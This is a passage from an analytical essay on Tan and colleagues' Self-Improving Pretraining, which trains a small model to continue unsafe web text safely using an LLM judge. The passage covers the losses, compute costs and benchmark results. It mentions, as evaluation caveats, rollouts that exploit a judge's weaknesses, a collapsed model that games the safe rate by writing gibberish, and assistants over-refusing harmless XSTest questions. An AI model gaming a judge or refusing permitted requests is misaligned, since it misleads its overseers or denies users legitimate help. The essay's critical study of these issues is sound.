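- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and the reference are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training then makes the critical reply ten times as likely and the clumsy insults a tenth as likely, the difference in the square brackets is log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the loss falls to about 0.49. As this difference grows, the loss pushes the model less strongly to widen it further.

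The scores decide which text is chosen and which is rejected but don't appear in the loss, so a win of 1.01 to 1.00 has the same effect as a win of 1.47 to 0.53. Noise in the judge's votes can therefore turn a near tie into a full update in the wrong direction. Taking the best and the worst of many candidates makes near ties less likely, but it also means that in a pool of seventeen, fifteen affect the update only through the quality comparisons.

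The loss depends on the gap between the two texts, so it can fall even if the chosen text becomes less likely, as long as the rejected text loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to other continuations, which the judge may never have scored. Fresh rollouts offer some protection because the model will start to generate these continuations, and the judge can reject any bad ones in later steps.

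### Reward-filtered likelihood training

The second way of using the scores is simpler. Reward-filtered negative log-likelihood training, or RF-NLL, takes the candidate with the highest score, y*, and trains the model to imitate it:

L_RF-NLL = −log π_θ(y* | x) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_t₋₁).

This is the ordinary pretraining loss from the first section, applied to a target the judge picked. In the example, the model would learn to write rollout A, and the program would discard the other three candidates.

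Imitation gives the model a steady target, which is useful when it can't yet write sentences. However, the model learns nothing from the clumsy insults, since no part of the loss directly lowers their probability, which falls only because the probabilities of all continuations must add up to one. RF-NLL also offers little when the best candidate is a typical rollout, because it then trains the model on text to which the model already assigns a high probability.

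### Learning from text the model didn't write

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are on-policy, which means that they learn from text the current model has just generated. If s(y) is the score of a continuation, they estimate the direction that raises the average score as

E over y ~ π_θ of [ s(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The notation y ~ π_θ means that the model itself has to draw the texts that go into the average. A person wrote the original suffix and the rewriter wrote the rewritten one, so neither can simply be added to this average.

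A standard correction weights each outside text by its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the source that wrote it. We don't know the source's probability for the original suffix, and although we could calculate it for the rewrite, the ratio would often be too small to be useful. If the rewriter gives each token of its text twice the probability that the model in training does, the ratio over 128 tokens is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so the example has almost no effect on training.

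DPO avoids the problem because it needs only the probabilities of two given texts under the model in training and the reference model, which the program can compute no matter who wrote the texts. Tan and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, for this reason, though they cite earlier work in which the two performed about equally well. RF-NLL needs even less information than DPO. They used GRPO to train the judge and the rewriter, where the model in training generated every text that received a reward.

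The original suffix and the rewrite matter most at the start of training. The model's parameters are random then, so all sixteen of its continuations are noise, and these two texts give it examples of real language after the same prefix.

### The training runs

Tan and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model in two settings. In the continued runs, they started from a pretrained Llama 2 model. In the from-scratch runs, they kept its architecture but reset its parameters.

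| | Main continued run | From-scratch runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 21,000 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Warm-up steps | 100 | 2,000 |
| Candidates | Original suffix and 16 rollouts | Rewrite, with either one rollout or the original suffix |
| Update | Online DPO | RF-NLL |

The safety training data were 257,154 RedPajama samples that the team selected for unsafe content. The continued run used 64 GPUs and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, with 256 prefixes per step. Its 2,000 steps covered 512,000 prefixes, or about two passes through the data. If the from-scratch runs used the same batch size and samples, they made about 21 passes, although cutting a document at different points can produce several different examples.

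Neither setting in the table combines the original suffix, the rewrite and rollouts. Tan and colleagues tested that combination in smaller comparisons, but their main continued-pretraining run uses no rewrites. The gains in that run therefore can't come from imitating the rewriter and must come from the judge's choices among the original suffix and the model's own rollouts. The from-scratch runs do use rewrites, so in those runs the teacher provides text as well as judgments.

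### Why rollouts win more often over time

In both settings, the judge chose the original or rewritten suffix relatively often at first, and chose rollouts more and more as training went on. This shift follows from the scores, so nobody has to schedule it by hand. The original suffix and the rewrite for a given prefix stay the same, while training improves the rollouts on the qualities the judge scores. On unsafe prefixes, the original suffix is at a further disadvantage because it is often unsafe itself.

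The share of wins for rollouts also depends on how many rollouts compete. In the continued run, sixteen of the seventeen candidates are rollouts, so a rollout would win 94% of the time even if all the candidates were equally good. A high share would therefore be unremarkable there, and only its rise over time is informative. The from-scratch curve is easier to interpret because one rollout competes with one rewrite, so equally good candidates would give a share of 50%.

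A rising share of winning rollouts doesn't prove that the continuations are getting safer, because rollouts that exploit a weakness in the judge would also win more often.

Early in a from-scratch run, rollouts take time to generate and rarely win, so a developer could start with only original and rewritten suffixes. Tan and colleagues suggest adding rollouts once the model has seen enough examples. One of their from-scratch versions used rollouts from the first step and the other never used them, so they haven't tested adding them partway through.

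### What the method costs

Next-token prediction takes little compute because one pass over a document gives the model a target at every position. Self-Improving Pretraining takes more because it uses the document for a single 128-token continuation, and it has to generate and judge candidates for that continuation before each update.

In the main continued run, the judge assesses the safety of each of the 17 candidates five times, making 85 judgments per prefix. If it also compares the quality of each of the 136 pairs five times, that adds 680 judgments, for a total of 765. With 256 prefixes per step, each model update would then require almost 200,000 judgments.

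Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, and generating one takes about two. Next-token training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 tokens therefore takes about 17 trillion operations. If the 8-billion-parameter judge generates only 100 tokens of reasoning for each of its 765 judgments, that takes about 1,200 trillion operations, more than 70 times as many, without counting the rollouts or the prompts the judge reads. The true ratio depends on how long the judge's reasoning is and how well the software reuses shared computation, but it is unlikely to be small.

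Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower, and they stopped at 16 rollouts because of the compute required. They tried to reduce the number of quality comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of candidates. Comparing each candidate with one fixed text cut the 136 pairs to 16 but produced worse models overall. Another option is to use a small judge. In later experiments, the team ran its 8B judge on the same eight-GPU machine as the model being trained, whereas GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines and slowed training.

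Rewrites take much less compute than rollouts. A developer could prepare them in advance because they don't depend on the current state of the model in training, and each document needs one rewrite instead of sixteen rollouts. Tan and colleagues think that training on originals and rewrites alone might not be much slower than next-token prediction.

They justify the full amount of computing by arguing that developers will have more and more computing power but may run out of new text, so a method that gets more out of each document would be worth the extra computing. This is a reasonable bet, but their safety experiments don't test it. A test would give next-token prediction as much computing power as Self-Improving Pretraining, to use on a larger model or more text, and they report no such comparison.

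### How far this is pretraining

The continued runs use pretraining text and no instructions, but they begin after ordinary pretraining has finished. They are also short. The main run trained the model on 512,000 suffixes of 128 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens. If the 1.4B model was pretrained on a similar number, these suffixes added about 0.003% to its training tokens.

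The type of training also differs. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) classes both pretraining and continual pretraining as passive, because the model predicts the next token in a fixed body of text, and contrasts them with training in which the model generates text and receives rewards. By that standard, the continued runs resemble post-training applied to web text. Tan and colleagues aren't consistent about the name either. A later chapter uses "midtrained", a common term for training between pretraining and post-training, to describe a model trained with almost the same safety set-up.

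The name matters because Tan and colleagues argue that post-training may be too late to correct a model's core behaviour, so developers should deal with safety while that behaviour is forming. A continued run can't test this claim because it starts from a model that has already learned to continue abuse.

The from-scratch runs are a better test, but they are small. With a batch size of 256, 21,000 steps give about 5.4 million suffixes and 690 million target tokens, if the loss covers only the suffix. That is about half a token per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is around twenty. These runs also use at most one rollout, so the strongest version of the method, online DPO with sixteen rollouts, has not been tested in even a short pretraining run from random parameters.

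*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that reinforcement learning can start earlier. The researchers trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. This improved reasoning from very early in pretraining and left the model's general abilities essentially unchanged. The result makes it more plausible that rollouts could be useful well before pretraining ends. But the problems they used had right or wrong answers, and judging whether a continuation is safe is less clear-cut.

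Tan and colleagues also applied judge-scored continuation to a larger model, again for reasoning. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on text with added reasoning, then had it think about a prefix before predicting the suffix. GPT-OSS-120B gave a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the original suffix well enough and 0 if it didn't. After 5,000 steps of this reinforcement learning, average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 0.22 to 0.34. The model being trained generated all the rewarded text, so they could use an on-policy algorithm.

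This shows that judge-scored continuation can work with a model almost six times as large. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the reasoning reward is for recovering the document's content, while the aim after an unsafe prefix is often to write something different. Tan and colleagues' safety runs all use the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

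## What the experiments found on unsafe prefixes

In the main continued run, the model's average safe rate rose from 76.9% to 91.1%. That average covers five sets of prompts, only one of which consists of unsafe prefixes in the sense used so far. Tan and colleagues built that set and took the other four from published benchmarks.

### Choosing and scoring the unsafe prefixes

The prefixes come from held-out RedPajama pages that passed the same filter as the training pages. The team describes the filter as selecting for "curse words or blocklist content", but the code they print requires both. If they ran the code as printed, a racist page with no curse words would be left out of the test. Obscenity lists and website blocklists both tend to target pornography, so sexual text probably makes up a good part of the test set. The team gives no breakdown by type of harm.

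GPT-OSS-120B selected the prefixes, keeping only those it labeled unsafe eight times out of eight. The model under test writes one greedy continuation of 128 tokens for each prefix, which GPT-OSS-120B also labels, using the same prompt as for selection.

Using GPT-OSS-120B both to select the prefixes and to judge the continuations has two drawbacks. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, the test will leave out prefixes with that harm and won't penalise a model for writing it. If it wrongly flags text as unsafe because of certain words, the test will contain too many prefixes with those words, and continuations that repeat them will count as unsafe. A model that only stops repeating those words would then improve more on this test than on prefixes chosen by people. This problem would be worse if the team had also trained against GPT-OSS-120B.

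### ToxiGen and XSTest

RealToxicityPrompts contains mostly non-toxic half-sentences. The other two benchmarks resemble unsafe web text even less and were designed for other uses.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) aimed to improve toxicity classifiers, which often flag harmless text for mentioning a minority and miss politely worded insults. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind, gave GPT-3 a selection, and had it write a similar one. The toxic examples came from hate forums and Reddit. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used a classifier to steer GPT-3 towards text the classifier would mislabel.

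About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords. One example claims that a group has been bred for sport and entertainment but is good for little else. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech.

This makes ToxiGen a useful complement to the RedPajama test, where every source page contains curse words. But if Tan and colleagues drew evenly from the dataset, half of their ToxiGen prefixes are benign. Implicit abuse is also the harm that a judge is most likely to miss when it doesn't see the prefix.

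*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the opposite failure, in which assistants refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made with small edits such as replacing the process with a person. The unsafe questions are meant to catch models that comply with everything, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they aren't a comprehensive test of safety.

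In Röttger and colleagues' original XSTest study, people marked each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A large Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Tan and colleagues instead have the model continue each question, then use GPT-OSS-120B to classify the continuation as safe or unsafe. Under this scoring, a model that refused every safe question would get close to 100% on the safe half of XSTest, although it would fail the original test. The safe half therefore can't show whether the training causes unnecessary refusals.

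### Safe rates on the five sets

The base model scores 50.0 and the trained model 77.7 in the "Unsafe Prefix" column of Tan and colleagues' main results table. These are quality win rates, not safe rates. GPT-OSS-120B receives an unsafe prefix with two continuations, one from the tested model and one from the base model, and picks the better one. The base model scores 50.0 because it is compared with itself. The safe rate on unsafe prefixes, listed in a separate table under "RedPajama test", rises from 68.0% to 93.4%.

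| Prompts | Base model | After more next-token training on RedPajama | After Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama test (unsafe prefixes) | 68.0% | 67.4% | 93.4% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 88.1% | 87.1% | 96.0% |
| ToxiGen | 80.1% | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| XSTest, safe questions | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 39.5% | 35.0% | 49.0% |

The share of unsafe continuations fell by about four fifths on unsafe prefixes, from 32.0% to 6.6%, and by about two thirds on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. On the unsafe XSTest questions, it fell by only about a sixth, from 60.5% to 51.0%.

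As expected, the gain is largest on text from the same source as the training data. The gain on ToxiGen is more encouraging because the training pages were full of swearing and ToxiGen has almost none, so the model seems to have learned more than to avoid a list of words. But some of the ToxiGen gain may come from benign prefixes.

Little of this carries over to direct requests, as the XSTest result shows. The training taught the model to steer half-finished web pages somewhere better, but included no questions like one asking for help with a murder. After training, the model still continued about half of the unsafe questions in a way the judge called unsafe. Röttger and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 refused all but one of them. The two studies scored replies differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that the method doesn't replace training on requests.

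The results don't depend much on greedy decoding. In a later chapter, Tan and colleagues report the average over eight randomly sampled continuations. On unsafe prefixes, the base model's safe rate is 70.2% when sampled and 68.0% when greedy. For a model trained with sixteen rollouts, it is 94.6% when sampled and 95.2% when greedy. These averages don't show how often at least one of the eight continuations is unsafe, which is the risk Gehman and colleagues measured.

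### How the average weighs the five sets

The unweighted mean of the five safe rates rises 11.8 points, from 72.2% to 84.0%. The reported average rises 14.2 points, from 76.9% to 91.1%. Tan and colleagues call the reported average a weighted average, and in a later table "sample-weighted", which suggests that each prompt counts equally.

It's possible to check this. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions, and the team used 1,000 unsafe prefixes from RedPajama to measure quality. Suppose that they scored the safety of the same 1,000, and that RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen contributed about 1,000 prompts each. The base model's average is then

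(1000 × 68.0 + 1000 × 88.1 + 1000 × 80.1 + 250 × 85.2 + 200 × 39.5) / 3450 = 76.9,

and the same weights give 91.1 for the trained model. Both match the reported figures. The prompt counts for two of the sets are guesses, but they fit well, and somewhat different counts would fit too.

With these weights, the unsafe XSTest questions make up about 6% of the average, compared with 20% in a simple mean, so the set on which the model does worst hardly affects the average. If the score on these questions had risen from 39.5% to 100%, the average would have been only three points higher than reported.

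The right average depends on the purpose. The RedPajama row shows how the model continues unsafe web text. The unsafe XSTest row is closer to what an assistant faces, although it covers only a small set of one-sentence questions.

For the model that received more next-token training on RedPajama, applying the same weights to the five separate rates gives an average of about 76.9, but the reported average is 75.5. Tan and colleagues describe the lower figure as a slight loss of safety and consider it unsurprising, since RedPajama contains unsafe text. Judging by the five separate rates, there was no loss on average. More next-token training on SlimPajama, a cleaner version of the same corpus, left the average at 77.0. So neither kind of ordinary training made much difference over a run of this length.

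### Sampling error

A safe rate measured on n prompts varies with the choice of prompts. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 200 prompts and a rate of 49%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. With 1,000 prompts, the interval extends about 3 points either way at a rate of 68% and 1.5 points at 93.4%. The next table combines the errors of both models, assuming that each of the three large sets has 1,000 prompts and that the two measurements are independent.

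| Prompts | Gain over the base model | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama test | 25.4 points | ± 3.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 7.9 points | ± 2.3 |
| ToxiGen | 13.0 points | ± 2.9 |
| XSTest, safe questions | 3.2 points | ± 5.9 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 9.5 points | ± 9.7 |

Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the gains on the three large sets. The gain on the safe XSTest questions is eight out of 250, which could easily be luck.

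The gain on the unsafe questions is less certain. It is 19 questions out of 200, and the margin of error in the table just includes zero. But that margin doesn't account for both models answering the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. On a paired test, a net change of 19 is significant at the 5% level unless the verdict changed on nearly half of the 200 questions. I expect fewer changes than that between two closely related models, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 9.5 points.

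These margins don't include variation between training runs, which may matter more. In Tan and colleagues' first chapter, a run with the original suffix and eight rollouts reached an average safe rate of 85.4%. A later chapter reports 92.3% for Self-Improving Pretraining with eight rollouts. The later run used eight votes per judgment instead of five and left out the original suffix, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if changes that small can shift the average by seven points, differences of two or three points between single runs are very weak evidence of which version of the method is better.

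### How much comes from the safety score

The team also trained models for other goals. One was rewarded only for quality and another for quality and factual accuracy, both using ordinary SlimPajama text. Neither reward measured safety, but the models' average safe rates were 84.9% and 85.1%, up from 76.9%. Each of these gains was more than half the 14.2-point gain in the safety run.

This has at least two possible explanations. A judge that scores text on whether it is coherent, accurate and "otherwise high quality" may mark down abuse without being told to. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge both in these two runs and in the safety test, so a model that learns to write text that GPT-OSS-120B rates highly might get better safety verdicts from it, whether or not people would agree with them.

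The extra six points in the safety run may not come from the safety score alone, because that run also used different text and a different judge. The benefit on unsafe prefixes could also be larger than the average across the five sets suggests, since those prefixes make up less than a third of it. A cleaner experiment would be to train on the same unsafe prefixes with only the quality score.

Safety training lowered the model's average on factuality tests from 42.3 to 38.0, while the run that rewarded accuracy reached 57.6. With safety training, the average on eight standard tests of general ability rose from 47.6 to 49.1.

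### Safe scores from meaningless text

Tan and colleagues compared versions of the method that differ in their candidates and updates. The table below gives the average safe rate over all five sets and the quality win rate on unsafe prefixes.

| Training | Quality win rate | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Imitate one rollout, no judge | 0.2% | 99.5% |
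| Imitate rewrites, no judge | 50.6% | 86.5% |
| Online DPO, always prefer the rewrite to a rollout, no judge | 83.1% | 77.7% |
| RF-NLL, rewrite and one rollout | 51.8% | 85.0% |
| Online DPO, original suffix and one rollout | 84.7% | 82.5% |
| Online DPO, rewrite and one rollout | 87.2% | 81.9% |
| Online DPO, 16 rollouts | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| Online DPO, original suffix and 16 rollouts (main run) | 77.7% | 91.1% |
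| Online DPO, original suffix, rewrite and 16 rollouts | 75.4% | 88.9% |

The safest model in the table is useless because it produces gibberish. During training, it generated a single rollout for each prefix and then trained on it as if it were a target from the corpus, with no judge involved. When the team inspected its output, they found meaningless sequences of words and symbols. Its average on the standard tests fell to 29.5, below the roughly 32 expected from random guessing.

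The mathematics of on-policy learning helps to explain the collapse. Training on the model's own rollouts without a score amounts to giving every continuation the same score, and the average update is then

Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The updates have no direction on average, so only sampling noise changes the model. When the noise makes the model's text a little worse, the next rollouts come from that worse model, and nothing corrects the decline. Meaningless text can't contain a threat or an insult, so the judge rates it safe.

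A safe rate should therefore always be read alongside a measure of quality. For the main run, the two figures together rule out this explanation. On unsafe prefixes, 93.4% of its continuations were safe and 77.7% were preferred to the base model's. If both figures come from the same prefixes, at least 71.1% of continuations were both safe and preferred (93.4 + 77.7 − 100). For the collapsed model, at most 0.2% can have been both.

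The base model isn't hard to beat, because small models often repeat themselves when they generate greedily. In a separate comparison, the trained model won 73.9% of the time for being less repetitive, so some of the quality gain may just be reduced repetition.

### When safety and quality move apart

Imitating the rewrites had almost no effect on quality but raised the average safe rate by 9.6 points, about two thirds of the main run's gain. It needs no rollouts or judge during training, so it looks like the obvious place to start for a developer who can't run hundreds of judgments per prefix.

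Using the same rewrites with online DPO had nearly the reverse effect. The rewrite was always the chosen text and a rollout was always the rejected one. The quality win rate jumped to 83.1%, but the safe rate hardly moved. I suspect the pairs carried little information about safety. The base model's continuations are already safe about two thirds of the time after an unsafe prefix, so the update often pushed the model away from a safe text simply because the model had written it. The reliable difference between the two texts in each pair is that the rewrite has better prose.

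Among the twelve models in the comparison that still wrote sensible text, the correlation between the safe rate and the quality win rate on unsafe prefixes is about 0.1. The "Unsafe Prefix" column reports the win rate, so it doesn't measure safety. The model trained on a rewrite and one rollout has the highest win rate, 87.2%, but its average safe rate of 81.9% is more than nine points below the main run's.

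Surprisingly, adding the rewrite to the best recipe, which used sixteen rollouts, lowered the safe rate from 91.1% to 88.9%. With fewer rollouts, the rewrite raised the safe rate, from 82.5% to 88.9% with one, from 86.2% to 86.6% with two, and from 85.2% to 88.4% with four. A rewrite probably helps most when the model is unlikely to produce a good alternative itself, and with sixteen rollouts, at least one is usually safe and fluent anyway. The 2.2-point drop is also small enough that it could be chance variation in training, so I wouldn't conclude that rewrites do harm.

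More rollouts did seem to help, though less steadily than Tan and colleagues suggest when they report that performance generally improves with the number. These are the results when the pool held the original suffix and a varying number of rollouts:

| Rollouts | Quality win rate, unsafe prefixes | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 85.2% |
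| 8 | 73.8% | 85.4% |
| 16 | 77.7% | 91.1% |

The safe rate barely changes between two and eight rollouts, then rises by almost six points at sixteen. In the later chapter, the same step from eight to sixteen adds only 0.4 points, from 92.3% to 92.7%. The quality win rate on unsafe prefixes is highest with one or two rollouts, even though quality on ordinary prefixes rises steadily with more rollouts, from 55.7% to 73.6%. Distinguishing a trend from noise would require several runs of each version with different random seeds.

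### Training from scratch

The from-scratch runs gave the following results. Quality is again measured against the fully pretrained base model.

| Training | Quality win rate, ordinary prefixes | Quality win rate, unsafe prefixes | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on original suffixes | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2% |
| Next-token training on rewrites | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7% |
| RF-NLL, original suffix and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4% |
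| RF-NLL, rollout and rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5% |

The model in the first row had no safety training and learned only from the unsafe RedPajama pages, yet its average safe rate is eight percentage points higher than the base model's 76.9%. It also loses about 98% of quality comparisons.

The likely explanation is that writing harmful text takes some skill. A threat has to refer to someone and propose something, and a model with so little training often can't stay coherent long enough to do both. If a fraction a of a model's continuations are coherent enough to be harmful, and a fraction h of those are harmful, the safe rate is 1 − a·h. For the base model, h is 23.1% if all of its continuations are coherent. A weaker model with the same h would have a safe rate of 85.2% if 36% of its continuations were too garbled to be harmful.

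The pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters beats the 1.4-billion-parameter base model in 66.1% of quality comparisons, but its average safe rate is only 71.0%. Across the three models without safety training, safe rates fall as writing quality rises. This pattern may not hold generally, because the models also differ in training data, and Gehman and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between GPT-2 and the far larger GPT-3.

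Tan and colleagues note that their trained 1.4B model is safer than the 8B base model, and take this as evidence that the gains aren't just distillation from a larger reward model. That argument seems weak to me, because the judge in the safety runs was built from the post-trained version of the 8B model. The preferences it passes on could come from post-training, which the base model didn't have.

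Self-Improving Pretraining raised the safe rate from 85.2% to 97.5% when training from scratch. Next-token training on rewrites alone reached 96.7%, which accounts for 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained. The remaining 0.8 points are about the size of the sampling error. The judge mainly improved quality, but unevenly. The version with a rollout did much better than the version without one on ordinary prefixes, with a win rate of 32.4%, but worse on unsafe prefixes, at 12.1% against 25.8%. The 31.1-point quality gain claimed in the abstract is for ordinary prefixes.

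Garbled text can't explain the higher safe rate of the two RF-NLL models, because their quality rose too. It is harder to rule out for the model trained on rewrites alone. That model's win rate on unsafe prefixes is 2.4%, the same as the baseline's, but a win rate this low can stay the same even when quality drops noticeably.

Training from scratch cut the share of unsafe continuations by 83%, from 14.8% to 2.5%, while the continued run cut it by 61%, from 23.1% to 8.9%. The difference could mean that safety training works better early in pretraining. But even the safest from-scratch model loses about seven out of eight comparisons on unsafe prefixes, so it may avoid some harm only because it can't yet write it. Testing the two explanations would require training both the from-scratch baseline and the safety-trained model until they write as well as the base model, then comparing their safe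 rates again.

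## Recognising unsafe text and writing safe text

A safe rate measures only what a model writes. A model too weak to write a coherent threat gets a high safe rate, but it would probably do badly at telling which of two forum posts is threatening. Writing safe text and recognising unsafe text are separate abilities, and they correspond to two different predictions by the same model. Production depends on

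Σ_{safe y} p(y | x),

the total probability that the model gives to safe continuations of a prefix x. Recognition depends on p(v | x, y), where v is a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", that the model writes after the text. Training can raise the first quantity without improving the second.

A model can recognise unsafe text and still continue it unsafely. Web pages that condemn hateful language are common, so if a user asks a base model whether the forum post that calls a family vermin is hateful, "yes" may be by far the most likely answer. But if the user supplies only the post, the most likely continuation is more abuse. *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful* (2026) offers some evidence that base models have this kind of unused knowledge. The paper reports a preliminary study in which guiding base models without safety training to reflect explicitly on safety was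 enough to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

A model can also write safe text without being able to recognise unsafe text. A model pretrained only on recipes would continue the post harmlessly, if clumsily, but couldn't identify what was wrong with it. The collapsed model from the last section is a real and extreme case. It had a safe rate of 99.5%, but it wrote gibberish, so it couldn't produce a useful verdict.

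Some good continuations require a model to both recognise unsafe text and write safe text. For example, a model must recognise an insult to write a reply criticising it, but it can write a paragraph about parking permits without doing so.

### Toxicity filters and toxicity identification

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured models' ability to recognise unsafe text separately from their ability to write safe text. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some models, they removed every document whose Perspective score was above a threshold, trying five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3.

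The researchers measured how safely the models write by having them continue prompts about gender, race and religion, as well as prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured how well the models recognise unsafe text by fine-tuning each one on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive text, including ToxiGen, and testing it on other examples from the same datasets.

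Models trained on filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxic text, even though every model received the same labelled examples afterwards. The drop in toxic output may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective both filtered the documents and scored the output. The recognition tests don't have this problem because they came with their own labels.

The result makes sense under next-token training, where each toxic document teaches a model both what such text looks like and how to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to separate the two lessons. Their method keeps high-risk tokens in the model's context but doesn't reward the model for predicting them. If H is the set of positions that hold such tokens, the simplest loss of this kind is

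L = −Σ_{t ∉ H} log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_t₋₁).

The model still has to use the toxic words to predict the harmless words that follow, but no term in the loss makes the toxic words more likely. Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way got better at recognising toxic content without writing more of it. Tan and colleagues similarly use an unsafe prefix only as context for the target in that update. Their method might therefore improve recognition too, but they don't test this in their first chapter.

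*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the effect of deliberately adding toxic text to pretraining data by mixing C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic but improved their internal knowledge of toxicity. When the researchers then steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text ended up less toxic. So learning to recognise toxic text during pretraining can make it easier to correct what a model writes later.

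### A verdict after each continuation

In their third chapter, Tan and colleagues train one model both to recognise unsafe text and to write safe text. They call the method post-thinking because the model writes its continuation first and then a short critique of it, ending in a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe". The set-up is the same as in Self-Improving Pretraining, except that the only candidates are up to sixteen rollouts, and the judge gives each one eight safety verdicts instead of five. Online DPO still uses the best and worst rollouts. The model also learns to follow each of those two rollouts with the judge's critique whose verdict is closest to the average.

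The total loss is

L = L_DPO(continuations) + ω · L_NLL(critiques),

where L_NLL is the ordinary next-token loss and ω is a weight. The team set ω to 5 after some experimenting, so that the model would learn both tasks.

Unlike the judge, the model has the prefix in its context when it writes its critique, so it could in principle catch the sentence about the unlocked back gate. But the model learns from the judge's critiques, and the judge would label that sentence safe, so the training discourages the model from using the prefix this way.

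At test time, the model writes eight continuations and then eight critiques of each, for a total of 64 critiques per answer. The program selects the continuation with the largest share of "Safe" verdicts.

### What training added and what choosing added

With sixteen rollouts in training, the model's greedy continuations had an average safe rate of 94.6%. When the model chose among eight continuations using its own safety judgments, the rate rose to 98.2%. Tan and colleagues report this as a gain of 7.1 percentage points over the 91.1% in their first chapter.

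Of that gain, 1.6 points come from a change of baseline, because Self-Improving Pretraining scores 92.7% when it is measured again in the third chapter, in a slightly different set-up. Learning to write critiques accounts for another 1.9 points, bringing the score to 94.6%. The remaining 3.6 points come from replacing one greedy continuation with the best of eight.

| Average safe rate | Greedy continuation | Mean of eight samples | Model's own choice | 8B judge's choice | GPT-OSS-120B's choice |
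|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.9% | 79.2% | – | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| Self-Improving Pretraining | 92.7% | 94.4% | – | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| With post-thinking | 94.6% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 99.4% |

Tan and colleagues argue that learning to critique improves the continuations themselves. The evidence is weak. The gain is 1.9 points for greedy text and 1.2 for sampled text, and similar runs in the two chapters differ by more than that. They also trained a version with four rollouts that did not imitate critiques. Its greedy safe rate on the unsafe XSTest questions was 54.5%, compared with 54.0% for the version that learned critiques.

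That pair of runs also clearly shows that a model can write safe text without being able to recognise it. The two models wrote about equally safe text. When each used its own verdicts to choose among eight continuations, the model that had learned critiques reached 73.5%, while the other reached 47.5%, no better than its average of 52.0% for a continuation picked at random.

The benefit of choosing is much clearer. Choosing among sixteen training rollouts cut the share of unsafe continuations from 4.4% for an average sample to 1.8%. Choosing also helps without any safety training. When the 8B judge picks from eight continuations by the untrained base model, the safe rate is 90.2%, almost as high as in the first chapter's main run. A developer who can run eight attempts and a separate judge for every answer could get much of the measured safety that way, but not the gain in quality.

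On the unsafe XSTest questions, the sample the model chose was safe 88.5% of the time. An average sample was safe 65.2% of the time for the same model and 60.9% for Self-Improving Pretraining without critiques. Training on critiques therefore added about 4 points, and choosing among samples added about 23. The gain from training looks larger with greedy decoding, from 52.5% to 69.5%, but those rates rest on a single continuation for each of 200 questions, so the averages over eight samples are more reliable.

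Surprisingly, the model picked a safe continuation more often than the 8B judge whose verdicts it was trained on. From the same eight continuations, the judge picked a safe one only 76.5% of the time on these questions. The model may benefit from having the question in its context, or training on thousands of verdicts may have averaged out some of the noise in them. Tan and colleagues don't test either explanation.

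Quality followed a similar pattern. On unsafe prefixes, the greedy win rate was 73.8%, a little below the 77.7% of the first chapter's main run. The win rate rose to 81.9% when the model chose among eight candidates.

### Verdicts that drift to "safe"

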